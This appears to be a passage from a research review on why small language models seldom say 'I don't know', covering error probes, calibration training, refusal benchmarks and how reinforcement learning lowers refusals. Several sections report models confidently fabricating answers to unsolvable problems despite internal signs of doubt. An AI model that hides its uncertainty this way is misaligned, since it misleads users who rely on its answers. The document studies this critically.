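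Gemma 2 writes one digit at a time, and nearly all of its errors were in the first digit, so the probes were trained on that digit. One set was trained to predict the digit that the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the last few layers. The accuracy for the correct digit is more surprising, because half the examples were sums that the model got wrong. Probes that predicted whether the model's digit would be correct were also right more than 90% of the time, and some approached 95%. Results were similar for Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

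Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes had simply learned to add the two numbers themselves. Probes trained on an early layer correctly identified each digit of the two numbers 88% to 100% of the time. If the probes were doing the addition, they should also have found the correct answer at that layer, but they found it only in the later layers.

This control is useful but not decisive, because adding two numbers from early activations is harder than reading one digit from them. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the late activations contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes clean up. The error detectors could also have scored well by recognising the kinds of sum the model tends to get wrong, since the correct examples came from all the sums it got right, and most of those were probably easy.

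The 90% figure also depends on a test set in which half the answers were wrong. In practice, Gemma 2 2B got only 1.04% of these sums wrong. Suppose the model does 10,000 sums and a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. The detector would catch 99 of the 104 errors but also flag about 495 correct answers, so five out of six warnings would be false.

A detector is more useful where the model makes more mistakes, as small models do in longer problems. Sun and colleagues therefore tested word problems that needed only addition, with larger numbers than usual. Detectors trained only on plain sums were about 85% accurate on a roughly balanced set of steps when the model wrote each step as an equation. When it wrote freely, the best detector, trained on a wider range of sums, was 72% accurate.

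The researchers then added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" whenever the detector flagged a step, and had the model redo the calculation. The detector had correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but the model corrected at most 21 of them (11.8%). With most wordings, the model left unchanged all 22 correct steps that the detector had wrongly flagged. The activations may contain traces of the right answer, but telling the model it had made a mistake rarely helped it produce that answer.

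### Why the check may come too early

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models check finished sums, suggests why small models don't use this information. It examined four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a short story problem with a worked solution, then completed a statement about whether the solution was valid. The numbers were single digits with a sum between 10 and 19.

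Some solutions contained a wrong sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16. Others had the right sum but a wrong conclusion, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The researchers paired each faulty solution with a correct version, and a model passed a pair only if it judged both correctly. On the pairs with a wrong sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 61%, Llama 3.2 3B passed 88%, Phi-3 passed 90%, and a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained for mathematics passed 99%.

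Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible by estimating how much each connection affected the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce each model's behaviour. These included attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compared the numbers in the solution with one another. The researchers call these "consistency heads".

Comparing numbers is enough to catch the errors in both examples. A model can detect that 13 and 16 don't match without adding 5 and 8. But this comparison should miss an error that is the same in both places. If a model adds 36 and 59 teas, writes 85 instead of 95, and then multiplies 85 by 3, every later mention of the total matches the wrong sum.

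The calculation took place mainly in higher layers, after the check. This order matters because a layer processing a new token can use earlier tokens only as they were represented at the same depth. A middle layer therefore can't use a result that a higher layer computed for an earlier token, unless the model has written that result as text. The second lookup in a multi-hop question can come too late for a similar reason.

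Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding activations from higher layers to lower ones. The models then became much better at detecting errors, and the researchers report that this effectively closed the gap between computing and checking. The result fits well with Sun and colleagues' finding that their detectors performed best in the last layers, since in both studies the useful information was present late in the network. The fit is only approximate, because the studies used mostly different models and one tested only very small sums.

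### Do small models suppress their doubt?

A stronger claim is that small models detect a problem with a question and then suppress the doubt. It comes from an informal experiment on Llama 3.2 1B and a similar Qwen 2.5 model, which compared ordinary questions with questions about fictional subjects, such as the freezing point of water at normal pressure and on "Planet Xylon". The experimenter converted each layer's activations into word probabilities, as if the network had ended there, and added up the probabilities of about a dozen words associated with doubt, such as "unknown", "unsure" and "fictional".

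On fictional questions, this total rose sharply to a peak at layer 11 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, then fell before the model produced its answer. Switching off certain attention heads raised the total slightly, which led to the claim that those heads suppress doubt.

The evidence doesn't establish that. The list of words was hand-picked and included "made", "up" and "exist", which are common in sentences that express no doubt. Their probability would also fall in later layers if the model simply settled on a different next word. Switching off two of the supposed suppressors raised the probability by only about 0.00001 and 0.00002, and the experiment doesn't show that this turned any fabricated answer into a refusal.

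The most direct test replaced a head's activations on a fictional question with its activations on an ordinary question. This lowered the total by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere. The Llama head attended unusually strongly to the invented words, and may detect rare words rather than assess whether the model can answer. In that respect it resembles the unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

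The claim could still be right, but the experiment covered only a few similar prompts and no sums. A better test would use many questions, including real ones with rare names, and check whether changing the supposed suppressors makes the model decline to answer.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training might teach a model to make better use of the signs of error. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers adjusted each model by adding a small set of weights and read the prediction from the model's activations.

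The models were trained to predict the probability that the original model gave to the right option. Before training, their stated estimates had almost no relation to this probability, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation rose to 0.73 on topics excluded from the training data. However, Yax and colleagues found that the predictions often tracked something other than self-knowledge.

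They compared the predictions with output consistency, a measure of how strongly the model favours one option over the rest, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when the model assigns every option the same probability and 1 when it assigns all the probability to one option.

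Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. The entropy H is about 0.24 bits, so consistency is 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88. The model's accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but consistency is 0.88 in both cases. A predictor that relies on consistency therefore gives the same high confidence whether the answer is right or wrong.

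The trained models made this mistake outside the subjects they had practised. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on most branches of medicine and tested on three others, including eye and skin diseases. Its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). On many questions it consistently chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy was close to zero, but it still predicted high accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing.

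In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions tracked accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. The training data included additions, subtractions and the harder multiplications, and the test consisted of easier multiplications. But when models trained on arithmetic answered medical or general questions, their predictions tracked consistency again.

Across all the tests, predictions were closer to true accuracy when a question resembled the training questions, and closer to consistency when it didn't. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned to judge how concentrated their own preferences are and to recall how well they do on familiar kinds of question. The first ability appeared early in training and worked on every subject. Only the second can reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently, and it doesn't carry over to unfamiliar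 subjects.

When the researchers placed the probe halfway through the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy, so the general signal doesn't simply come from the output. This limits what training can achieve for factual questions. A model can learn a common misconception as firmly as a fact, and its preference for one option may not show the difference. Arithmetic leaves more room for improvement, because a model can recompute a sum by another method and compare the results.

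### When does a readable sign count as a used one?

Researchers train a probe on hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong, but the model doesn't have these labels when it replies to a user. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that any later part of the network uses it. Yax and colleagues also changed the network itself, adding weights that served only to predict accuracy. With those weights in place, the model could no longer answer the questions. Good predictions from the altered network don't show that the original network had made the same estimate.

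To show that a model uses an internal sign, researchers have to change the sign and see whether the reply changes. The known-name features in Gemma 2 meet that standard, as does the confidence that Kumaran and colleagues connect to a refusal threshold in a larger Gemma model. The arithmetic probes don't, because Sun and colleagues read the activations without altering them. Bertolazzi and colleagues did alter activations, and the model's verdicts improved when information from later layers reached earlier ones. This is good evidence that the checking layers would use the information if they had it, but don't get enough of it in an ordinary run.

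Small models sometimes fail to admit that they don't know an answer even when there are detectable signs that they are wrong. In the tests of Second Guess, half of the wrong answers were unstable, but the models almost never chose "I don't know" for them. The evidence suggests that errors a model repeats consistently lack such signs, since sampling, Second Guess and the general signal in trained models all miss them. Rewarding refusals can prevent these errors only by teaching the model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

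## Does better reasoning make a model more willing to refuse?

If the café problem left out the price of tea, a careful solver would get as far as 95 teas and then find no price. Small models rarely refuse, perhaps because they don't reason well enough to notice such gaps. If so, refusals should become more common as reasoning improves, both in larger models and in models trained to reason. If the training explanation is right instead, developers could make a model better at solving problems without making it more willing to refuse, or the reverse.

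### Missing facts and missing conditions

The amount of reasoning needed to refuse depends on the question. A model that doesn't know where Douglas Jackson was born can refuse if it has some sign that the fact is missing, and the unknown-name features in Gemma 2 provide that sign without multi-step reasoning. When a question leaves out a price needed for the answer, the model has to work out which quantities it needs before it can notice that the price is missing.

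*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked several models 350 short questions, including some about real but little-known artworks and research papers and some about invented ones. The models refused more often when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, while an obscure one may appear just often enough to encourage a guess. If this is right, these refusals depend on familiarity, and a model could get better at mathematics without refusing more of these questions.

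Some unsolvable problems are also easy to spot. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) created several hundred of its unsolvable problems by deleting everything before the final question. In the café problem, that would leave "How much does the café earn from tea?", which clearly has no answer, even before any calculation. Jialin Ouyang's *TreeCut* (2025) makes unsolvable problems that are harder to spot. It arranges the quantities in a word problem as a tree and removes a condition that the answer depends on, so the rest still looks like an ordinary problem.

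Altered competition problems can be harder still. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite such problems to make them unanswerable. In one original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, then erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the missing one is 7. The rewritten version doesn't give the starting number. One model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was right, because the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 have the required average. But 7 is still a possible answer too, and the model had to notice this to refuse.

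### Refusal in larger and smaller models

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, and tested 20 models on them. Some of the questions without definite answers are about things nobody knows, rest on false premises or depend on opinion. Others leave out details or concern facts that have changed since the model's training. Llama 3.1 8B classified which replies were refusals, with 88% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample. The study also counted requests for clarification and clearly hedged answers as refusals, so its definition is broader than the one used here.

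The Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters refused almost the same share of unanswerable questions on average. Across the models tested, the more accurate ones tended to refuse more of the word problems that had their context removed, but fewer of the questions whose answers had changed since training. Better reasoning could plausibly help with the word problems, but it can't reveal that a stored fact is out of date.

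Factual tests show no steady trend with size either. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted refusals across SimpleQA and FreshQA, a test that includes recent facts and false premises. Qwen2.5-14B refused 1,136 questions and Qwen2.5-32B refused 2,492, although their accuracy on SimpleQA was almost the same, at 6.0% and 5.3%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 got 21.4% right and refused only 480 questions. All three models are larger than what this report counts as small.

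Liu, Liu and colleagues report the clearest results on unsolvable mathematics in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (AAAI 2026). They gave five reasoning models 1,000 of the rewritten competition problems, told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, and allowed 10,000 tokens for each reply. They count everything except a refusal as a failure, but many of the failures were replies that reached the token limit without an answer. The last column of the table leaves these out, because a reply with no answer is not a confident fabrication.

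| Model | Refused | Fabricated an answer | Ran out of tokens | Refusals as a share of finished replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% | 76% |

Both models with 14 billion parameters refused more often than the smaller models in their families. But R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also fabricated slightly more answers than the 7-billion-parameter version, because it finished more of its replies and some of those additional replies were wrong. Qwen3-8B refused more often than the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so a model's family mattered more than its size.

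The better solvers were also not always more willing to refuse. On a separate set of hand-checked problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 70% of the solvable ones and refused 21% of the unsolvable ones, while Qwen3-8B solved only 61% but refused 47%. Qwen3-8B's replies to solvable problems were longer, so a token limit may have cut some off before they reached the right answer. Song and colleagues found that about 13% of a sample of the rewritten problems were not properly unsolvable, but these faulty problems can't explain the pattern, because refusal rates on the hand-checked set were close to those in the table.

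The main test in *HalluHard* shows a more consistent benefit from size, but it measures errors rather than refusals. The models answered questions about law, medicine, research and coding over three turns of conversation. Across the four subjects, the hallucination rate averaged 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI has not disclosed their parameter counts.

In every subject except coding, the rate is the share of a model's claims that the cited source doesn't support. A true claim with the wrong source counts as an error, and a refusal isn't counted because it makes no claim. The falling rates are therefore good evidence that the larger GPT-5 models make fewer errors of this kind, but not that they are more willing to refuse.

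### What reasoning training does to refusals

Song and colleagues measured refusals before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, all of them solvable. A right answer earned one point and anything else earned none, although every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused less often on each of three sets of unanswerable questions, a drop the researchers call the "hallucination tax". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from refusing 30% of unsolvable word problems to 8%.

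The reward accounts for much of this, because checking whether a solution existed was wasted effort when every training problem had one.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar decline in Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The model generally refused more unanswerable questions after learning from example answers, and more again after learning from comparisons of better and worse answers, but it refused fewer after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For questions that left out necessary context, however, refusals dropped sharply at the first stage. The researchers suggest that the examples included few questions of that type.

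Their best-known result comes from larger models. They compared two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, to the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models refused unanswerable questions 24% less often. Refusals fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most, although the 32-billion-parameter model got more of the solvable problems right.

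The researchers stopped the models' thinking after 4,000 tokens and then made them answer, which could turn an unfinished reply into a fabrication. In tests by Liu and colleagues, many replies to unsolvable problems ran past 10,000 tokens. But allowing more thought didn't restore refusals. As Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit for the 32-billion-parameter model from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy on solvable problems rose, but refusals did not improve on one set of unsolvable word problems and fell on another.

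The effect of reasoning varies by model. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 refused more often with thinking switched on, especially when the item was real but obscure, while DeepSeek-V3.2 refused less often. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. OpenAI may also have rewarded refusals when it trained the thinking mode, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

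Reasoning can also lead a model to make more claims. In samples of at most five claims per reply to the legal questions in *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 made 1,184 checkable claims at low reasoning effort and 1,454 at high effort. About 45% lacked support in both cases, so the extra effort produced roughly 100 more unsupported claims. GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it reasoned, but the unsupported share fell from 46% without reasoning to 26% at high effort, and the number of unsupported claims fell too.

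### Better confidence scores, fewer refusals

Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasoning training improves a model's judgement of its own answers. They compared ordinary models with versions trained to imitate long written reasoning, and with versions that then also went through reinforcement learning. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The table shows the versions with 14 billion parameters, the smallest in the study. AIME is the American school competition mentioned earlier.

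| Measure | Ordinary model | After imitating reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: right answers | 11.3% | 46.7% | 57.7% |
| AIME: calibration error | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| AIME: AUROC | 0.670 | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| SimpleQA: right answers | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| SimpleQA: calibration error | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| SimpleQA: AUROC | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| SimpleQA and FreshQA: refusals | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |

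Calibration on AIME improved mostly because the models got more answers right. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that calculation, average confidence fell only from about 87% to 80%, while accuracy rose by 46 percentage points. The AUROC is better evidence that the models' self-assessment improved, because higher accuracy alone doesn't raise it.

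The benefit did not extend to SimpleQA, where accuracy and AUROC hardly changed and calibration got worse. Refusals on the two factual tests fell by 91%. Reinforcement learning further improved calibration on AIME but barely changed the number of refusals. A model can therefore get better at expressing doubt about its mathematics without becoming more willing to admit that it doesn't know a fact.

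Better reasoning may not explain the whole drop in refusals. The prompt asked for the model's "best guess", so the reasoning versions may have refused less partly because they followed instructions better. They were also built from Qwen's base model, without the general training that the ordinary version received, which may have taught it to refuse. The comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues avoids this second problem because both of their reasoning models started from instruction-tuned ones.

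However, obedience to the prompt can't explain the confidence scores, because a model can follow an instruction to guess and still give a confidence of 5%. The version of the 14-billion-parameter model trained by imitation attempted some factual questions that the ordinary version refused. It got only 2.4% of them right, with a calibration error of 0.72, so its average stated confidence must have been about 74%.

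### How a model can express doubt and still give a flat answer

Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they judged the models' written reasoning together with the final answers than when they judged the final answers alone. Some doubts that appeared in the reasoning were missing from the answers.

Liu and colleagues took replies that ended in fabricated answers, interrupted the reasoning at several points, and asked for an answer each time. The models answered "I don't know" for 19% to 47% of these problems, depending on the model. By the end of the reasoning, a probe could also tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones with over 80% accuracy in most of the models. The researchers conclude that the models recognise when a problem has no solution but answer it anyway.

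That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. When the researchers interrupted these replies, the models refused only 6% to 37% of the time on average, and even a rare refusal is likely to turn up at least once if the researchers ask often enough. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and the models explained correctly for 81% to 98% of the problems that had ended in fabrication. But that request told the models that something was wrong with the problem. The results do show that the models sometimes leaned toward refusing and could often identify the flaw once told to look for it.

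The doubts a model writes in its solution may have more to do with correcting that solution than with deciding whether to answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" in solutions to mathematics problems. Reasoning models sometimes rechecked a step even when no error had surfaced, which ordinary models rarely did. But most of these doubts were misplaced. In the four reasoning models tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, the solution was on a wrong path in only 16% to 37% of the cases where the model expressed doubt.

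This may explain why a model that expresses doubt so often goes on to give an unqualified answer. On solvable problems, a model that refused whenever it expressed doubt would mostly discard sound work, so rewarding right answers favours expressing the doubt, checking the step and carrying on. On an unsolvable problem, the same habit can lead a model to resolve its doubt with an assumption, for example that there were 18 numbers on the blackboard. The later steps then rely on that assumption, and a short final answer can leave it out.

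Kim and colleagues also found that a little training can change how often a model expresses doubt. They trained five models on 800 of the models' own correct solutions, written under an instruction to express no uncertainty. After this training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 9 of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, down from 15. The sample is small, but all five models got worse, so expressing doubt seems to help models solve problems. The experiment didn't measure refusals. Because the habit is so easy to train, the number of times a model writes "Wait" is a poor measure of how uncertain it is.

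### Training a model to refuse

If refusal depended mainly on reasoning ability, training a model to refuse should have little effect unless it also made the model better at solving problems. R-Tuning, an early method from Hanning Zhang and colleagues in 2023, checks which training questions a model answers correctly, then trains it to mark those answers as sure and the others as unsure. The labels depend on what each model knows, so the method can address cases where the model lacks the facts.

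Song and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning with 10% of the training problems replaced by unsolvable versions, for which the model earned the point only by refusing. The table compares the result with training on solvable problems alone. GSM8K measures accuracy on solvable word problems, and SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions.

| Model | Refused unsolvable word problems | Refused SelfAware questions | Right on GSM8K |
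|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The three larger models learned to refuse most of the unsolvable word problems, but they didn't get better at solving ordinary ones. Their accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points on GSM8K, and on four harder sets the changes ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8. The models may have learned to check for missing conditions, which is a form of reasoning. The scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so they don't show how many solvable problems the models refused.

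The share of unsolvable problems in training affects when a refusal pays. Suppose a model gives probability u to a problem having no solution, and has probability p of solving it if there is one. A refusal earns u points on average, and an answer earns (1 − u) × p. Refusing is better when

u > p / (1 + p)

If the model would solve a problem half the time, refusing is the better choice once u is above one-third. If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, u is the share of unanswerable problems in the training set. When that share is 10%, the model should refuse only problems it would solve less than 11% of the time. When it is 50%, the model should refuse every problem it isn't sure to solve.

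This may help explain the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When 10% of its training problems were unsolvable, it barely learned to refuse in mathematics. With 30%, its average refusal rate across the three unanswerable sets rose to about 90%, while its average accuracy on solvable problems stayed at about 49%. Given enough examples, even a model this small could apparently learn to tell many unsolvable problems from solvable ones. With 50%, refusals rose a little further, but accuracy fell to 43%. Accuracy on solvable problems also fell in the larger models, from 36% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

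The models received no reward for refusing a solvable problem, just as they received none for a wrong answer, so the training did not teach them to refuse problems that were too hard for them. It also didn't directly teach them to refuse when they didn't know a fact. Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the SelfAware results that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. But nobody can answer the questions in that test, such as where all aliens are located. The tests of answerable questions were all in mathematics, so they would not have exposed a model that refused every factual question, even what the capital of France is.

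Liu and colleagues raised refusals without training the reasoning models. While a model worked on a problem, a separately trained probe estimated whether the problem was unsolvable. When the estimate passed a threshold, the program inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything was missing, then ended the reasoning. On the hand-checked problems, refusals rose from 17% to 61% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 47% to 75% for Qwen3-8B. Across all five models, accuracy on the solvable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points, so the models refused few problems they would otherwise have solved.

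The intervention also removed the difference in refusal rates between the two sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen. The 7-billion-parameter model had refused 21% of the unsolvable problems and the 14-billion-parameter model 37%. Afterwards, both refused 74%, and they gave the correct reason for 62% and 63% of the problems, respectively. The probe did part of the detecting, but it used the smaller model's own activations, and that model still had to find the flaw. Its lower initial refusal rate therefore doesn't show that it was less able to recognise these problems.

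Another approach rewards accurate confidence instead of refusals. In July 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with its answer. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

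p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, so overstating confidence lowers the reward. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.04 when the model states 20% confidence and −0.45 when it states 90%. The model still gets a higher reward for being more accurate. An answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 when the model states 60%.

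The rule also rewards a model for detecting its own errors. A model that is right on 30% of questions and states 30% confidence every time earns 0.09 on average. If it could tell exactly which answers were right, it would earn 0.30. Damani and colleagues report that RLCR makes calibration much better with no loss of accuracy. But RLCR doesn't itself produce refusals, and somebody still has to choose the confidence below which the model should withhold its answer.

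In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, given earlier, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had nearly the same accuracy, but only gpt-5-thinking-mini refused often. Both are reasoning models of undisclosed size, so training a model to reason does not prevent it from refusing. The refusals also don't look random. If o4-mini had answered a random 48 of every 100 questions, it would have got only about 12 right, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right from the same number of attempts. To get that many right while refusing at random, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have had to be able to answer almost twice as many questions correctly as o4-mini.

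## An experiment that separates the explanations

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing in one model, and they usually used different models and questions, so it is hard to tell how the effects combine. A better test would use one small model and one set of questions, and would supply facts, allow written steps and reward refusals, separately and together.

The set should include two-hop factual questions and word problems. For the factual questions, researchers would supply or withhold the facts, and either let the model write out steps or make it answer immediately. Word problems state most of the facts they need, so researchers would supply or withhold a calculator instead. The calculator should accept only one operation at a time, so that the model still has to set up the problem and use each result in the next step.

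Researchers would ask the model every question under three prompts in each of these conditions. The first prompt requires an answer, and the second allows "I don't know". The third also allows "I don't know", and it tells the model that a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −3. The first prompt shows which questions the model gets wrong when it has to answer, so researchers can calculate the silence factor under the other two.

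The researchers would then train a copy of the model to reply "I don't know" to questions the original got wrong and to repeat the original's answers to questions it got right. This training adds no facts or worked solutions, so the copy should be as accurate as the original on new questions when it has to answer. If it isn't, the training changed more than its refusals.

### What each explanation predicts

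In the table, "accuracy" is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and "refusals" is the share it refuses to answer among the questions it would get wrong.

| Intervention | Weak reasoning | Missing knowledge | Training to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | Accuracy: small rise. Refusals: little change. | Accuracy: large rise. Refusals: may fall, because less looks unfamiliar. | Accuracy: may rise. Refusals: little change. |
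| Written steps | Accuracy: large rise. Refusals: rise, because the model checks better. | Accuracy: little change. Refusals: little change. | Accuracy: may rise. Refusals: little change. |
| Calculator, for sums | Accuracy: small rise. Refusals: little change. | Accuracy: large rise if the model has stored sums too weakly. Refusals: little change. | Accuracy: may rise. Refusals: little change. |
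| Stated penalty | Accuracy: falls. Refusals: rise, but about as much on questions it would get right. | Accuracy: small fall. Refusals: rise on unfamiliar subjects. | Accuracy: small fall. Refusals: large rise, unless habit overrides the prompt. |
| Copy trained to refuse | Accuracy: falls. Refusals: rise, but about as much on questions it would get right. | Accuracy: small fall. Refusals: rise on unfamiliar subjects. | Accuracy: small fall. Refusals: large rise. |

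The explanations are compatible, so a model's accuracy could match one column while its refusals match another. The effect of written steps on refusals is the most direct test of the claim that better reasoning makes a model more likely to refuse.

The stated penalty is a weaker test because defenders of the training explanation can account for either result. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically refused less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override training. But the four large models in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues improved when the prompt offered half credit for refusing, and that result also fits a habit learned in training.

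The copy trained to refuse provides a stricter test. If it refuses mostly the questions it would otherwise get wrong, the original probably had information that could predict its errors, but its answers did not reflect it. The copy could instead have learned which kinds of question the original tends to get wrong, so the researchers should test it on subjects left out of its training.

### Why neither cause has a share of its own

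In this invented example, a model has to answer 100 two-hop questions in each of four conditions.

| | Answers at once | Writes steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without the facts | 30% right | 40% right |
| With the facts | 40% right | 80% right |

Supplying the facts adds 10 points if the model answers immediately and 40 if it writes out steps. Researchers who add the facts first will credit the facts with 10 points and the steps with 40. If they add the steps first, the figures are reversed.

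Averaging over the two orders gives each cause (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain. The two shares add up to the full gain of 50 points, but they don't show how much each cause's contribution depends on the other. Accuracies of 30%, 55%, 55% and 80% would also give each cause 25 points, even though each would then add 25 points with or without the other.

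The interaction is 80 − 40 − 40 + 30 = 30 points in the original example and zero in the alternative. If neither kind of help ever turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model needs both facts and steps to answer at least 30 of the 100 questions in the original example. There is no single correct way to divide those 30 between missing knowledge and weak reasoning, so researchers should publish all four accuracies.

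### Published studies that come close

No published study appears to test every combination of these interventions in one small model. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested supplied facts and reasoning training, separately and together, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a copy of each model on about 462,000 examples of mathematical reasoning, which should teach it to reason at length without adding scientific facts. They then gave both versions short, general facts extracted from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about science questions. For comparison, they also gave each version facts from its own reasoning, which added text but little new information.

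The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the averaging rule to the published accuracies. GPQA is the science test mentioned earlier, and MMLU-Pro is the general test.

| Model and test | Neither | Facts only | Training only | Both | Share for facts | Share for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 34.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 53.5% | 13.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.1% | 43.6% | 36.2% | 53.8% | 16.1 points | 8.6 points |
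| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 59.0% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 74.0% | 8.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 47.7% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 69.0% | 11.1 points | 10.2 points |

The order matters little here, because the interaction is never more than 3.4 points in either direction. Facts have the larger share in every row, but this probably overstates how much knowledge the models lacked. A list of relevant facts also hints at how to solve the problem, because choosing which facts to use is part of reasoning. When Li and colleagues extracted facts from the trained Qwen model's reasoning on MMLU-Pro, the original model could answer 82% of questions about those facts, yet supplying them still raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59.0% to 63.7%. The study did not measure refusals.

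*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured both accuracy and refusals. It tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, 700 that an older copy of the game's wiki could answer and 300 about features documented later. The models answered without the wiki, after one search of it, or after up to two further searches. Thirteen of them answered both with thinking on and with it off.

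One search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%. It also raised the share of unanswerable questions on which they admitted ignorance from 17.1% to 56.4%. According to the table above, supplying facts should cause little or no rise in admissions of ignorance, but the passages retrieved for the unanswerable questions did not contain the missing fact. They probably made it easier for the models to detect that the fact was missing.

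Without the wiki, thinking significantly reduced admissions of ignorance in 8 of the 13 models and increased them in none. This is evidence against the idea that more reasoning brings more refusals. However, many of the lost admissions became claims that the item in the question did not exist. Thakur and colleagues did not count these claims as refusals, and counting them changes the measured effect of thinking. They measured refusals only on unanswerable questions, so the results don't show how often a model refuses an answerable question that it would get wrong.

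### Prompts and checking code

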